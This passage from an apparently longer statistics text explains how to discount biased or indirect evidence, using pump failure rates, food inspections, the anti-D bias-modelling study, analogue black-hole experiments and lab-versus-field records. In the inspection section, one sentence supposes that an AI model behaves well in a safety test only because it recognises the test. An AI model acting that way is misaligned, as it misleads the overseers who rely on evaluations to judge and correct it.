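Allowing for a bias that is equally likely to be a factor of ten up or down leaves the median estimate unchanged but raises the average.

A second engineer has no earlier opinion about pumps and knows only the bench result of 0.1%. If the true rate is equally likely to be ten times higher or ten times lower, it is either 1% or 0.01%. The average of the two is 0.505%, about five times the measured rate, because a rate ten times higher adds 0.9 percentage points while a rate ten times lower subtracts only 0.09.

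With a full bell curve the gap is wider. If belief about the logarithm of a rate follows a bell curve with spread $s$, then

$$\text{mean} = \text{median} \times 10^{\,1.15\,s^2}$$

which for a spread of 1.0 is 14 times the median, or 1.4%. Some of that comes from impossible rates above 100%. Counting those as 100% brings the mean down to about 1.2%. (This leaves out sampling error, which would add a little.)

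If the hospital expects to give a million infusions, the median rate implies 1,000 failures, but the expected number is 12,000. Nearly nine tenths of those expected failures come from the one-in-six chance that the true rate is above 1%. The mean rate is also very sensitive to the bias spread. With the same measured rate of 0.1%, the mean is 0.19% for a spread of 0.5 and about 5% for a spread of 1.5. The mean depends heavily on the upper tail of the curve, which is the part the bench test constrains least.

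The test still lowers the first engineer's expected rate, from about 1.9% to about 1.1%. The earlier figure was also above her median, because her starting belief was lopsided in the same way. Her expected rate falls by slightly more than her median does, since the narrower spread trims the high end. But it is still well above her median of 0.64%, so if harm grows in proportion to failures, she should multiply the mean by a million rather than the median. She should also report the spread beside the mean so that others can see where it came from.

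### Asking people how large the biases are

The calculations so far require an expected bias and a spread. Turner, Spiegelhalter and colleagues (2009), in *Bias modelling in evidence synthesis*, show how to get them from informed people. In their example, a pregnant woman with Rhesus-negative blood who carries a Rhesus-positive baby may develop antibodies that harm a later baby. Injections called anti-D, given during pregnancy, are meant to prevent this. Eight studies had compared women with and without the injections, but only one was a randomized trial, and the doses, populations and outcomes often differed from the British practice they wanted to judge.

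For each study, they first imagined an idealized version, much like the target trial in ROBINS-I. They compared the real study with this version to find *internal* biases, such as poorly matched groups, and then compared the idealized study with the target question to find *external* biases, such as a different dose.

They also sorted the biases into two kinds. An *additive* bias shifts the result by an amount that doesn't depend on how well the treatment works, while a *proportional* bias multiplies the treatment's effect. Turner and colleagues worked with the logarithm of the odds ratio, where the odds ratio is the odds of a bad outcome with treatment divided by the odds without it. Suppose the true ratio is 0.5 and a study shows 0.25. Either an additive bias that halves the ratio or a proportional bias that doubles its logarithm could explain the difference. If the treatment did nothing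 and the true ratio were 1, the additive bias would still produce a ratio of 0.5, which would look like a benefit. The proportional bias would leave the ratio at 1, because the logarithm of 1 is zero and doubling zero doesn't change it.

Recruiting the two groups from different populations causes an additive bias, while giving a higher dose than in the target setting causes a proportional one. The distinction matters a lot to someone who cares mainly about the sign of an effect, because a proportional bias can't reverse it.

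Each assessor judged what effect an additive bias might produce if the treatment did nothing, and how much a proportional bias might stretch or shrink the effect. For each bias, they marked a range that they thought twice as likely to contain the truth as to miss it. Such a 67% range covers about one standard deviation either side of the centre, so on a log scale its midpoint gives the expected bias and half its width gives the standard deviation.

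Later reviews that used the method show how assessors express direction, or the lack of it:

- *Objectively Measured Physical Activity and Fat Mass in Children* gives a range of −0.1 to 0.1 as an example for a small bias from lost participants whose direction the assessor can't anticipate. The expected bias is 0 and the spread is 0.1.
- *Routine Antenatal Anti-D Prophylaxis in Women Who Are Rh(D) Negative* gives 0.4 to 0.8, all on the side that favours the treatment, as an example for a major bias of known direction. Its midpoint in logarithms is a ratio of 0.57.
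- *Dietary energy density and adiposity* lets an assessor who thinks studies of adults irrelevant to children mark a range so wide that those studies get practically no weight.

The last example shows that "irrelevant" is just the far end of the bias model.

Turner and colleagues also calculated how much a range of possible bias adds to an estimate's uncertainty. In a trial with 10 bad outcomes in each group, the sampling variance on the natural log scale is about 0.2. A range that allows a ratio of 0.7 in either direction has a standard deviation of 0.36 and adds 0.13 to that variance. This raises the standard error by 28%, about as much as having six bad outcomes in each group instead of ten. A range of 0.9 in either direction raises the standard error by less than 3%.

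The four assessors were the paper's own authors. One Swedish study they assessed compared women treated from 1973 to 1977 with women from an earlier, overlapping period, and its unadjusted odds ratio was 0.24. The assessors expected several of its additive biases to favour the treatment, and correcting for them moved the ratio to 0.39. The proportional biases went in both directions. The Swedish women received a larger dose than the British target, which exaggerates the effect, but on one occasion instead of two, which weakens it. Correcting for both additive and proportional biases gave a ratio of 0.37, with a 95% interval from 0.03 to 4.68, so the study alone provides very little evidence about the treatment's effect.

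The pooled results held up better:

| Biases corrected | Pooled odds ratio | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.28 | 0.17 to 0.46 |
| Additive only | 0.29 | 0.14 to 0.57 |
| Additive and proportional | 0.25 | 0.11 to 0.56 |

The estimate barely changed, but its variance almost tripled. The interval is still well below 1, so the evidence that the injections work holds even under a fairly pessimistic view of the studies. Correcting for additive biases alone nearly doubled the standard error of the largest study. The weight formula predicts this, because uncertainty about bias matters most when sampling error is small.

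The pooled ratio doesn't depend on one person's judgements, since using each assessor's opinions alone gives 0.26, 0.25, 0.26 and 0.31. But the four assessors wrote the paper together and agreed on the checklists beforehand, so they could easily have missed the same biases. After the corrections, the studies no longer disagreed by more than chance and bias would explain. Turner and colleagues take this as a sign that they had dealt with the biases, and the adjusted estimates were closer together. But the typical variance within a study had also almost tripled, and any set of studies will be compatible if the intervals are wide enough. Turner and colleagues also treated biases as independent from one study to the next, although they expect them to be positively correlated, and they conclude that the studies deserve even less weight than the analysis gave them.

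### When a more extreme result should count for less

With bell curves, the study gets the same weight whatever its result, so a more extreme result always moves the estimate further. For example, a reader might be confident that a failure rate is near 1%, with a standard deviation of 0.5 orders of magnitude, and then see a study that reports 0.0001% with a total error of the same size. The formula puts her new estimate at 0.01%, halfway between the two on a log scale and four standard deviations from each. She ends up confident in a number that neither her experience nor the study supports.

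*Bayesian heavy-tailed models and conflict resolution* (O'Hagan and Pericchi, 2012) reviews fifty years of work on conflicts between sources of information. The usual remedy is a *heavy-tailed* curve, which gives very large errors a small but real probability, where a bell curve gives them almost none. When two sources conflict badly, a heavy-tailed model generally relies on one and discards the other, partly or completely, as the conflict becomes more extreme.

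In the pump example, suppose there is a 90% chance that the bench is decent, with a bias spread of 0.3 (a factor of two), and a 10% chance that something is badly wrong with it, such as an alarm that fails to log, with a bias spread of 3 (a factor of a thousand). The overall bias spread is √(0.9 × 0.3² + 0.1 × 3²) = 0.99, about the same as the 1.0 in the earlier calculation, but the distribution has a different shape. The engineer's starting median is still 1%, and each test has enough runs to keep the sampling error at 0.2.

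| Bench result | New estimate, bell-curve bias | New estimate, mixed bias | Chance the bench is badly wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.64% | 0.24% | 7% |
| 0.01% | 0.41% | 0.46% | 78% |
| 0.001% | 0.26% | 0.83% | over 99.9% |

(The estimates are averages on the log scale, converted back to percentages.)

If the bias is mixed, a result of 0.1% moves her estimate much further than before, because the bench is probably decent and the result isn't far from what she expected. A result of 0.001% hardly moves her estimate, because it is so far from her experience that a broken alarm is a much better explanation than an exceptionally good pump. The same bias spread can therefore justify a larger or smaller update, depending on the result and the shape of the uncertainty.

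Heavy tails can also have the opposite effect if they are on the prior. Gagnon (2021) studies regression models of this kind, in which the prior loses influence when the data contradict it. If the engineer had seen only three pumps, she should be readier to doubt her 1% estimate than the bench test, and should move further toward an extreme result. How far she moves should depend on whether she thinks her experience or the test is more likely to be badly wrong.

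O'Hagan and Pericchi say that the theory's formal results fall far short of covering models as complex as those in routine use. It is also tempting to blame the test for any unwelcome result. The engineer can guard against this by writing down, before she opens the manufacturer's report, how low or how high a failure rate would make her suspect the bench.

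## Updating belief in a claim when the study may not bear on it

A food inspector thinks there is a 25% chance that a restaurant's kitchen is unsafe on an ordinary night. She announces a visit a week ahead and finds the kitchen clean. The staff knew she was coming, so the study setting differs from the ordinary night that the claim is about. For each account of what an announced visit measures, she can ask how probable a clean report was if the kitchen is unsafe, and how probable if it is safe. She can't subtract a bias from "clean" the way the pump engineer could adjust a failure rate.

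### Averaging over the ways the study could work

If the visit works as intended, an unsafe kitchen gets a clean report 30% of the time and a safe one 90% of the time. The likelihood ratio is 0.3 / 0.9 = 1/3, so her prior odds of 1 to 3 become 1 to 9, and her belief that the kitchen is unsafe drops from 25% to 10%.

But a week's warning may let any kitchen hide its habits. In that case the report depends on how well the staff prepared, and a clean one is equally likely from a safe or an unsafe kitchen. She puts that probability at 60%. The *trust weight* is the probability that the study bears on the target claim in the way it was meant to, and she sets it at 0.3. She then averages the two accounts, once for each state of the kitchen:

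- if the kitchen is unsafe, a clean report has probability 0.3 × 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.51
- if it is safe, a clean report has probability 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.69

The likelihood ratio is 0.51 / 0.69 = 0.74, and her belief falls to 20%. In general, with trust weight $\tau$, probabilities $a$ and $b$ of the result under a true and a false claim when the study works, and probability $u$ when it is uninformative,

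$$\text{likelihood ratio} = \frac{\tau a + (1-\tau)\,u}{\tau b + (1-\tau)\,u}$$

The uninformative part adds the same amount to the top and bottom of the ratio, which pulls it towards 1 and limits how far any single result can move her. An ideal visit would never pass an unsafe kitchen and always pass a safe one, so $a = 0$ and $b = 1$. With the same trust weight, the ratio would still be 0.42 / 0.72 = 0.58, and she would end at 16%. A more thorough inspection can lower her estimate by at most another four points. To get below 16%, she needs a reason to trust announced visits more, or a different kind of evidence.

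The value of $u$ matters as much as the trust weight, and people rarely think about it. If an uninformative visit would almost always produce a clean report (95%), whether or not the kitchen was well prepared, the report takes her only to 21%. If an uninformative visit would seldom produce a clean report (10%), perhaps because inspectors who can't see the real state of a kitchen tend to find fault anyway, the report takes her to 14%. So she should ask how often an uninformative visit would produce a report like this one.

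The formula also assumes that the visit is as likely to work in an unsafe kitchen as in a safe one. This can be badly wrong, because the staff of an unsafe kitchen have more to hide. Suppose that uninformative visits nearly always end in a clean report ($u$ = 0.95), and that visits work in 40% of kitchens overall. If they work equally often in both kinds, a clean report lowers her probability that the kitchen is unsafe to 20%. If they work in 50% of safe kitchens but only 10% of unsafe ones, she ends at 24%, almost where she started.

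### When the result might read backwards

Some restaurants clean hardest before an announced inspection because they have the most to lose. If the inspection mainly detects this effort, a spotless kitchen is a sign of an unsafe one. The probabilities then swap, so that unsafe kitchens pass 90% of the time and safe ones 30%. The same worry applies to an AI model that behaves well in a safety test only because it recognises the test.

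The inspector gives the backward reading a 10% chance, keeps the intended reading at 30%, and leaves 60% for "uninformative". The probability of a clean report is now 0.09 + 0.09 + 0.36 = 0.54 if the kitchen is unsafe and 0.27 + 0.03 + 0.36 = 0.66 if it is safe. The ratio is 0.82, so her belief that the kitchen is unsafe falls only to 21%.

With $t$ for the weight on the intended reading and $r$ for the weight on the backward one, the gap between those two probabilities is

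$$(t - r)(a - b)$$

The uninformative reading adds equally to both, so the direction of the update depends only on whether $t$ or $r$ is larger. Equal weights leave her at 25%. If the backward reading is more likely, a clean report should raise her belief. With 30% on the intended reading and 40% on the backward one, for example, it rises to 27%.

This condition holds only when the backward reading is an exact mirror image of the intended one, which it usually isn't. For example, unsafe kitchens that scrub hard might pass 95% of the time, while safe ones pass 85%. The backward reading then has a gap of 0.1 in the wrong direction, while the intended reading has a gap of 0.6 in the right one, so the backward reading would have to be six times as likely as the intended one to cancel it. Someone who argues that a reassuring result is really alarming needs to show that the story is plausible and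 that, under it, the result is much more probable if the claim is true than if it is false.

### Why a surprising result lowers trust

The trust weight of 0.3 is the inspector's opinion before the visit, and she should update it on the result. Leaving the backward reading aside, she expected a clean report with probability 0.25 × 0.3 + 0.75 × 0.9 = 75% if the visit works and 60% if it is uninformative. A clean report is therefore slight evidence that the visit works, and her trust rises to 35%. Her final belief is the weighted average of her beliefs in the two cases, 0.35 × 10% + 0.65 × 25% = 20%, which matches the earlier figure.

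A dirty report would instead lower her trust to 21%, because she thought a working visit had a 25% chance of producing one and an uninformative visit had a 40% chance. With full trust, the report would raise her belief in the claim from 25% to 70%, but with partial trust it would raise it only to 35%.

Noor and Yang (2026), in *Belief Updating without Complete Trust*, give this way of updating a foundation in the theory of rational choice. They imagine someone who receives a signal and a description of the process behind it, and they list conditions that her choices would satisfy if she followed Bayes' rule and believed the description. One condition, *homogeneity*, is that only the ratios between the probabilities matter. A signal with probabilities 0.5 and 0.05 should move her exactly as much as one with probabilities 0.05 and 0.005. Noor and Yang prove that if she satisfies all the conditions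 except that one, then she updates as if the signal had probability

$$\tau\,\sigma(s \mid \omega) + (1-\tau)\,\rho(s \mid \omega)$$

in each state of the world $\omega$. Here $\sigma$ is the process described to her, $\rho$ is her own alternative account of where the signal $s$ came from, and $\tau$ is her trust. So partial trust doesn't require her to abandon Bayes' rule. She applies it to a larger set of possibilities.

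Their example of why homogeneity fails is a text message asking for money, which prompts worry when it comes from a family member but looks like a scam when it comes from an acquaintance. Suppose, for illustration, that each person has a 10% chance of being in real need, and that 1% of the messages under each name come from a scammer, who always asks for money. The family member asks half the time when in need and 5% of the time otherwise. The acquaintance asks a tenth as often in both cases.

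| Sender | Ratio at face value | Trust that the message is genuine, after the request | Chance of real need |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relative | 10 | 90% | 49% |
| Acquaintance | 10 | 48% | 31% |

The two requests have the same ratio at face value and the same prior trust. They differ only because acquaintances so rarely make genuine requests that a scam becomes a serious rival explanation.

The same thing can happen with results that are too good. Suppose the inspector's visits are uninformative because this restaurant prepares the same way every time, so it either passes every announced visit (60%) or fails every one. Three clean reports in a row lower her probability that the kitchen is unsafe from 25% to 18%, but ten in a row lower it only to 21%. A working visit finds some fault in one safe kitchen out of ten, so even a safe kitchen would pass ten working visits in a row only 35% of the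 time. An unbroken run therefore suggests that the visits are detecting preparation instead of safety.

The alternative account $\rho$ can combine several possibilities. The inspector's uninformative and backward readings, weighted 6 to 1, combine into a single $\rho$ under which a clean report has probability 0.64 from an unsafe kitchen and 0.56 from a safe one. Noor and Yang also consider a sender with an agenda, who reports the favourable signal whatever the truth. They show, too, that clerical error reduces trust less than its probability might suggest. If there is a 50% chance that somebody garbled the records, turning 10% of clean reports into dirty ones and 20% of dirty ones into clean, the trust weight is 0.85 rather than 0.5, because garbled records still carry most of the information.

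Too little trust can also make people unduly confident in what they already think. For example, two inspectors might start at 25% and 75%, and both give a trust weight of 0.3 to a visit that in fact works as intended. Averaged over the reports each would expect from a working visit, the first ends at 23.5% and the second at 76.4%. With full trust, each would end, on average, where she began. The shift occurs because each discounts a report more heavily when it contradicts her opinion. Noor and Yang call this *confirmatory updating*, and prove that it occurs when the described process is more accurate than the reader's alternative account in both states.

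Noor and Yang distinguish their result from a classic experiment in which Lord, Ross and Lepper gave the same mixed evidence about capital punishment to supporters and opponents, and both sides became more convinced of their views. In Noor and Yang's model, one favourable and one unfavourable signal can't make two people's beliefs diverge if they share the same trust weight and the same $\rho$. To diverge, they must also disagree about how an untrustworthy study would behave. Two readers who diverge over the same evidence can therefore compare their assumptions about that behaviour.

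The theorem doesn't determine what the trust weight should be. It also assumes that $\tau$ and $\rho$ stay fixed as the described process varies. This limits where it applies, since a restaurant that adapts its preparations to each new kind of inspection would need a different $\rho$ for each.

### Shrinking the ratio with a power instead

A simpler way to discount a study is to raise its likelihood ratio to a power between 0 and 1. Statisticians call this the *power prior*. Joseph Ibrahim and Ming-Hui Chen developed it for using historical data in a new analysis. It generalizes the "equal but discounted" relation that the pump engineer considered. With a power of 0.3, the inspector's ratio of 1/3 becomes (1/3)^0.3 = 0.72, and her probability ends at 19%.

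That is so close to the 20% from partial trust that the choice of method might seem not to matter. The two come apart when the result is more decisive:

| Chance of the result if unsafe / if safe | Full trust | Trust weight 0.3 | Power 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 / 0.9 | 10% | 20% | 19% |
| 0.01 / 0.9 | 0.4% | 17% | 8% |
| 0 / 1 | 0% | 16% | 0% |

Raising the ratio to a power doesn't limit how far repeated results can lower a belief, as with the discounted bench runs. Ten clean reports at a power of 0.3 would lower the inspector's belief to about 1%, even if the staff prepared for every visit. A positive power also can't reverse an update, since a ratio below 1 stays below 1. And the adjustment doesn't depend on how rare the result was. Noor and Yang list a rule of this type, which the economist David Grether proposed in 1980, among those that keep homogeneity.

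The power is appropriate when the observations partly repeat one another. If the inspector swabs 100 surfaces but neighbouring surfaces nearly always match, the swabs might give her as much information as 30 independent ones, and a power of 0.3 is a fair approximation. Her doubt about announced visits is different. Either the staff hid their usual habits because of the warning or they didn't, and she can't find out which by taking more swabs on the same day.

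### What earns the trust weight

So far we have only assumed the 0.3. Physicists and philosophers have argued about where such a number could come from when nobody can check the target.

In the 1970s Stephen Hawking calculated that black holes should give off a faint glow of heat. For the black holes astronomers can observe, this *Hawking radiation* would be millions of times colder than the background radiation that fills space, so they have almost no prospect of detecting it. In 1981 William Unruh pointed out that sound in a moving fluid can obey equations of the same form as those in Hawking's calculation. Where the fluid flows faster than sound, no sound can escape upstream, just as no light escapes a black hole. Such a "dumb hole" should emit the sonic equivalent of Hawking radiation. In 2016 Jeff Steinhauer reported observing this effect in an ultracold gas. Should his result raise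 anyone's belief that real black holes radiate?

Dardashti, Hartmann and colleagues (2016) argue in *Hawking Radiation and Analogue Experiments* that a result in a laboratory gas does not bear on black holes merely because the same equations describe both. The assumptions that justify the equations could hold in the gas and fail in the black hole. If the two sets of assumptions are independent, the laboratory result gives no reason to change belief about black holes.

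A weakness that both calculations share could connect them. Hawking's derivation traces the radiation back to waves of extremely high frequency near the edge of the black hole, where physicists expect the theory he used to break down. The fluid version has the same problem with waves shorter than the distance between molecules. Unruh and Ralf Schützhold argued in 2005 that, under certain conditions, the unknown high-frequency physics makes almost no difference to the radiation in either case. Dardashti and colleagues use this general claim as their linking variable, X. Both the black hole model and the laboratory model are more likely to be right if X is true, so the laboratory result raises belief in X, which in turn raises belief in the black hole model. An article in Nautilus compares this to smoking, which causes both yellow fingers and heart disease, so yellow fingers are evidence of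 heart disease although neither causes the other.

The model needs three more propositions. M is that the standard model describes black holes adequately, A is that the corresponding model describes the laboratory system, and E is that the experimenters observe the radiation. With $x$ for the prior probability of X, the change in belief in M is

$$\frac{x(1-x)}{P(E)}\,\big[P(M|X) - P(M|\text{not }X)\big]\,\big[P(A|X) - P(A|\text{not }X)\big]\,\big[P(E|A) - P(E|\text{not }A)\big]$$

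Each bracket is one link in the chain. If any is zero, the laboratory result has no bearing on black holes. If all are positive and X is neither certain nor impossible, belief in M rises.

Suppose X has a 50% chance of being true. M and A each have probability 0.9 if X is true and 0.3 if it is false, and the radiation appears with probability 0.9 if the laboratory model is right and 0.1 if it is wrong. Belief in M starts at 60%. One successful experiment raises it to 72%, a second in a different medium to 81%, and a third to 86%. It never passes 90%, because laboratory work can at most make X certain, and even then M has only a 90% chance. Dardashti and colleagues prove that such a ceiling always exists. The largest possible gain is $(1-x)$ times the first bracket, and with the values they tried, three or four successful experiments could reach it if X was more likely than not at the start.

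They also prove that, when X is more likely than not, physicists learn less about black holes from a laboratory system the more confident they already are in its model. An experiment in superfluid helium-3, whose basic physics is less certain, should therefore count for more than one in an ultracold gas. Physicists need X to explain a surprising success in a poorly understood system, but not to explain one that everyone expected.

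### The charge that this assumes what is at issue

Crowther, Linnemann and Wüthrich (2018), in *What we cannot learn from analogue experiments*, reply that the argument is circular. They say analogue experiments can confirm that anything accurately described by current black hole theory will radiate, but not that the theory accurately describes actual black holes, which is the open question. Connecting X to M already presupposes that black holes probably belong in the same class as the fluids. They find it absurd that laboratory work could make physicists ever more certain about black holes without anyone observing one.

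They compare it to a disagreement between a functionalist and a dualist about whether the population of China as a whole could be conscious. The functionalist thinks that anything with the right organisation is conscious, and the dualist doubts it. If both accept that conscious humans are evidence about the population, observing thousands of them would raise the probability a little each time. The dualist will object that observing humans, however many, has no bearing on the question.

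The defenders have a good answer to part of this, which is that the link can be as weak as a reader likes, and a weak link gives a weak update. If M is only one percentage point more likely with X than without it, and X has a 50% chance, an unlimited number of laboratory successes can raise belief in M by at most half a percentage point. Crowther and colleagues anticipate the point that the required link is tiny, and answer that the real question is whether to draw the connection at all. But a reader can draw the connection and still set the first bracket, the difference X makes to the probability of M, to zero, in which case the study doesn't change their belief in M.

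The objection is still partly right, and splitting X in two shows why. A single fact about high-frequency physics may settle the matter for both fluids and black holes, or there may be a separate fact for each, in which case experiments on fluids are evidence only about fluids. If the first possibility has a 30% chance and the other numbers stay the same, one successful experiment raises belief in M from 60% to 64% instead of 72%, and unlimited successes raise it to 69% instead of 90%.

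That 30% is a trust weight. No number of experiments on fluids can change it, because both possibilities predict the same laboratory results with the same probabilities. Crowther and colleagues are therefore right that support for the link has to come from somewhere else. That doesn't make the update zero, unless the reader has a reason to set the trust weight at zero.

Evans and Thébault (2019), in *On the Limits of Experimental Knowledge*, argue that scientists can gain knowledge of an inaccessible target if they can support the inference from source to target with distinct and independent kinds of reasoning, which they call "inductive triangulation". The *Annotated bibliography* (2023) of work on the philosophy of astrophysics describes one of their cases, the making of chemical elements inside stars. Nobody can manipulate a star, yet few people doubt that laboratory physics bears on stars.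 This case counts against a blanket rule about inaccessible targets, but it lends less support to inferences about Hawking radiation, where the independent support is thin. The argument by Unruh and Schützhold, for instance, assumes a violation of relativity at very small scales that Crowther and colleagues say experiments have made unlikely.

Linnemann and Wüthrich (2026), in *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly*, have since restated the objection in a form that is harder to answer. They focus on the first bracket, the difference that X makes to M. If it is negative while the other two are positive, the formula turns confirmation into disconfirmation, as in the backward reading. With the two values swapped in the example, one successful experiment would lower belief in M from 60% to 48%. Since current arguments for a positive difference are far from conclusive, they don't think a result that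 depends so heavily on that difference should count as confirmation.

They take their standard from research on gravitational waves. Early analyses of colliding black holes used deliberately uninformative priors, and the researchers treated any conclusion that depended strongly on those priors as a reason to collect more data. Their caution was justified. For one collision, the first analysis had ruled out a net spin of zero along the orbit. A better prior, based on a catalogue of similar collisions, made zero possible again and lowered the estimated mass of the larger black hole from about 45 to about 38 times the mass of the sun.

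Linnemann and Wüthrich then pose a dilemma. If the link between X and M rests on speculative theory, nobody should have much confidence in it. If it rests on a well-tested theory of black holes, physicists can already use that theory to determine whether black holes radiate, and the fluid experiments add nothing. The dilemma seems to omit cases where a person has moderate grounds for thinking that two systems share a weakness without having a tested theory of either, as doctors had grounds for testing drugs on animals long before they understood the biology. On Linnemann and Wüthrich's account, the philosopher Grace Field takes roughly this position, accepting that analogue experiments could offer a small but not a significant amount of support. Field is pessimistic, though, about finding a satisfactory argument for the link.

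The remaining disagreement is partly about the word "confirmation". Linnemann and Wüthrich reserve it for updates that rest on well-supported priors. Someone who has to act before better evidence arrives still needs a number, and can use the small update while acknowledging how much it depends on the trust weight. If no single trust weight seems defensible, trying a range of them will show whether the direction of the update depends on which one is chosen.

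The inspector can do better than the physicists because she can check her target directly. She can make unannounced visits to a sample of restaurants a few weeks after their announced ones and compare the reports. If unsafe kitchens had passed the announced visits far less often than safe ones, she can give the next clean report a higher trust weight. If they had passed more often, the backward reading is correct, and a clean report is evidence that a kitchen is unsafe.

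## Finding the size of the correction in past records

Researchers in several fields can check for bias as the inspector and the pollsters can, by comparing an artificial study with a more realistic result for the same question. The gaps between the two indicate how large the bias has usually been. Someone reading a new study with no realistic result to compare it to can use the spread of these past gaps to estimate how large its bias might be. The older cases together form a *reference class*.

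Suppose the engineer who guessed a bias spread of 1.0 in base-10 logarithms (a factor of ten) for the infusion pump finds both bench and hospital failure rates for eight older pumps. The log bench rate minus the log hospital rate was −0.9, 0.4, −0.2, 1.1, −0.6, 0.7, −0.3 and −0.2.

1. The gaps average zero, so the bench has no visible tendency to flatter pumps or to malign them.
2. Their standard deviation is 0.68, which is a variance of 0.46.
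3. Some of that variance is chance. If each rate has a sampling error of 0.2, chance accounts for 0.2² + 0.2² = 0.08, which leaves 0.38, or a spread of 0.61.
4. Eight pumps locate the average gap only to within 0.68 / √8 = 0.24. Adding the square of that to 0.38 gives a spread of 0.66 for a ninth pump.

The bench result of 0.1% now lowers her median from 1% to 0.45%, instead of to 0.64%, because she uses 0.66 rather than 1.0 in the weighting formula.

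This works only if the ninth pump resembles the other eight. If it is the first one with wireless controls, she should use a wider spread or reserve a small probability for a much larger error, as she did for the broken alarm.

### Records in which the gaps point both ways

Psychology has a large record of this kind. In *Revisiting Truth or Triviality* (2012), Mitchell collected 82 meta-analyses (pooled summaries of many studies) that reported separate average effects for laboratory and field studies, or at least for less and more realistic conditions. He expressed each effect as a correlation, *r*, which is 0 when two things are unrelated and 1 when they move together perfectly.

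The average effect was .17 in both the laboratory and the field. The mean gap was only .01, but the gaps had a standard deviation of .18, about as large as a typical effect. Laboratory results were therefore about right on average, but any one of them could be much too high or much too low.

In 30 of 215 comparisons (14%), the effect had the opposite sign in the field from the one in the laboratory. Reversals were most common among small laboratory effects (23% of those up to .20) and much rarer among medium ones (6%) and those above .40 (3%, a single case). The Psychologist explains that a small change is enough to reverse the sign of a small effect.

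Individual results may still need correcting when the mean gap is near zero. Mitchell's fitted line predicts a field effect of .639 times the laboratory effect, plus .062. A laboratory effect of .50 predicts .38 in the field, and one of .05 predicts .09. Large effects tended to shrink in the field and very small ones to grow. A prior centred on typical effects already pulls results towards the middle, so applying the fitted line as well would make the same correction twice.

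Results differ more between settings in development economics. *How Much Can We Generalize From Impact Evaluations?* (Vivalt, 2020) compared evaluations of programmes such as cash transfers and deworming to see how well the result in one place predicts the result in another. The data covered 635 papers with 15,024 estimates for 20 kinds of programme (Collins, *Generalisability*). For the median combination of programme and outcome, one study predicted the sign of a similar study's effect 61% of the time, and a naive prediction of its size was off by about 249%. If positive and negative effects were equally likely beforehand, and the 61% held for both, a positive result elsewhere would give a likelihood ratio of 61 / 39 ≈ 1.6 for a positive effect here.

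Predictability varies widely around that median. Vivalt's slides from 2019, based on an earlier version of the analysis with a median of 67%, list a few combinations of intervention and outcome whose sign was predictable at least 90% of the time: bed nets and malaria, conditional cash transfers and school enrolment, and text-message reminders and attendance. For microfinance and financial literacy training, most predictions were only slightly better than chance. Sampling error made up 9% of the variation in results, so larger trials in the same places would have improved the predictions very little.

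Two similar programmes are exchangeable in the sense used for the pump, so we have no reason to expect a larger effect from one than from the other. Knowing who runs each programme does give us a reason. Vivalt found that programmes run by governments had smaller effects than those run by academics or charities, even after allowing for sample size. A ministry reading about a charity's pilot should therefore expect a smaller effect from its own programme, though the actual effect could be well above or below what it expects.

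### Records in which the average has a direction

People often say they would pay more than they actually do when asked for the money. Economists call the difference *hypothetical bias*. Haghani, Bliemer and colleagues (2021), in *Hypothetical bias in stated choice experiments*, report that earlier meta-analyses of willingness-to-pay surveys found that people overstated what they would pay by a factor of 1.2 to 3.13. Somebody who says $100 might therefore pay between $32 and $83. The direction of the bias is fairly clear, but its size is not. The range comes from differences between whole meta-analyses, so the range for a single survey could be wider still.

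The direction of the bias is less consistent when respondents choose between options with different features and prices. Haghani and colleagues reviewed 57 articles that compared such choices with more realistic ones, and found mixed evidence on both the size and direction of the bias. The bias was often negligible in health experiments but often large in experiments on consumer goods and transport.

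The bias also depended on the quantity being measured. Many studies found bias in the total amount people would pay, or in how many would buy at all, but little in how they traded one feature against another. A transport planner could therefore trust such a survey on how much extra fare passengers would accept for a faster train, but not on how many would take the train.

A past comparison can give the wrong size for the correction if its benchmark is also biased. In one experiment that Haghani and colleagues describe, people overstated what they would give to a wildlife campaign but not what they would pay for a voucher. The researchers who ran it suggested that people enjoy looking generous. If so, real donations made in front of an experimenter may also be too high, and the measured gap between stated and real donations would then understate the bias.

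Nudges, small changes in how organizations present a choice, have the most lopsided record here. DellaVigna and Linos (2022) compared trials in academic journals with 126 randomized trials by two "nudge units" that apply behavioural research in the United States. Collins reports that nudges raised take-up by an average of 8.7 percentage points in the academic trials and 1.4 in the nudge units' trials. The average bias is clearly towards overstatement. However, the two groups tested different nudges, so there are no matched pairs from which to estimate the spread of the bias directly.

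### What publication does to the record

Most of that gap had little to do with moving nudges out of universities. DellaVigna and Linos attribute about 70% of it (about 5 of the 7.3 points) to selective publication, made worse by small samples, and most of the rest to differences in the nudges themselves.

Selective publication can create a gap between published and later results even when the setting makes no difference. Suppose a nudge raises take-up by 2 points everywhere, and every trial has a standard error of 2 points. If a journal prints only statistically significant increases, a trial needs an estimate above 3.9 points to be published, which about 17% of trials reach by luck. The published estimates would average about 5 points, while later trials published regardless of their results would average 2. A reader comparing the two would wrongly attribute the 3-point drop to the new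 setting. The published estimates would also vary less than the standard error implies, with a standard deviation of 0.9 points instead of 2.

The right correction therefore depends on whether the study would have been released regardless of its results. A reader should expect the full overstatement in a journal article about a nudge. For a trial that its organizers would have released regardless, the reader should expect only the part that comes from differences in the nudge and the setting. Applying the journals' correction to such a trial would make the estimate too low.

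The same problem occurs in medicine. Van Zwet and colleagues (2023) used the Cochrane Database, a large collection of trial results, as a reference class for clinical trials. They found that statistically significant estimates tend to seriously exaggerate treatment effects, because trials have less power to detect the real effects than their designers assume. A reader can use their results to look up how much a typical trial with a given p-value overstates the effect and how often it has the wrong sign. This adjustment corrects for chance within the trial's own setting, so a doctor with a different kind of patient still needs a spread of possible corrections for the change of setting.

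Selection seems to distort a result's size more than its sign. *A statistical case for qualified scientific optimism* analyzes 16 public collections of results from diverse fields and suggests that most of the statistically significant results have the right sign.

Mitchell's mean gap of .01 may be misleading for the same reason. If journals preferred striking results from both the laboratory and the field, both averages could be too high by the same amount, and the gap between them would still be zero. Researchers also rarely test an effect in the field after it has failed in the laboratory, so the record probably has too few cases in which laboratory studies missed a real effect.

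### A narrow class or a broad one

Every study belongs to many reference classes. A trial of a painkiller in mice is also a trial of a painkiller in animals, and an animal study, and a preclinical study with 20 subjects. A narrow class resembles the new case more closely but has fewer past cases in it. Mitchell's data show how much the choice can matter:

| Class of comparison | Pairs | Lab-field correlation | Standard deviation of the gap |
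|---|---|---|---|
| All psychology | 216 | .71 | .18 |
| Organizational behaviour | 18 | .97 | .09 |
| Personnel selection and training | 14 | .92 | .12 |
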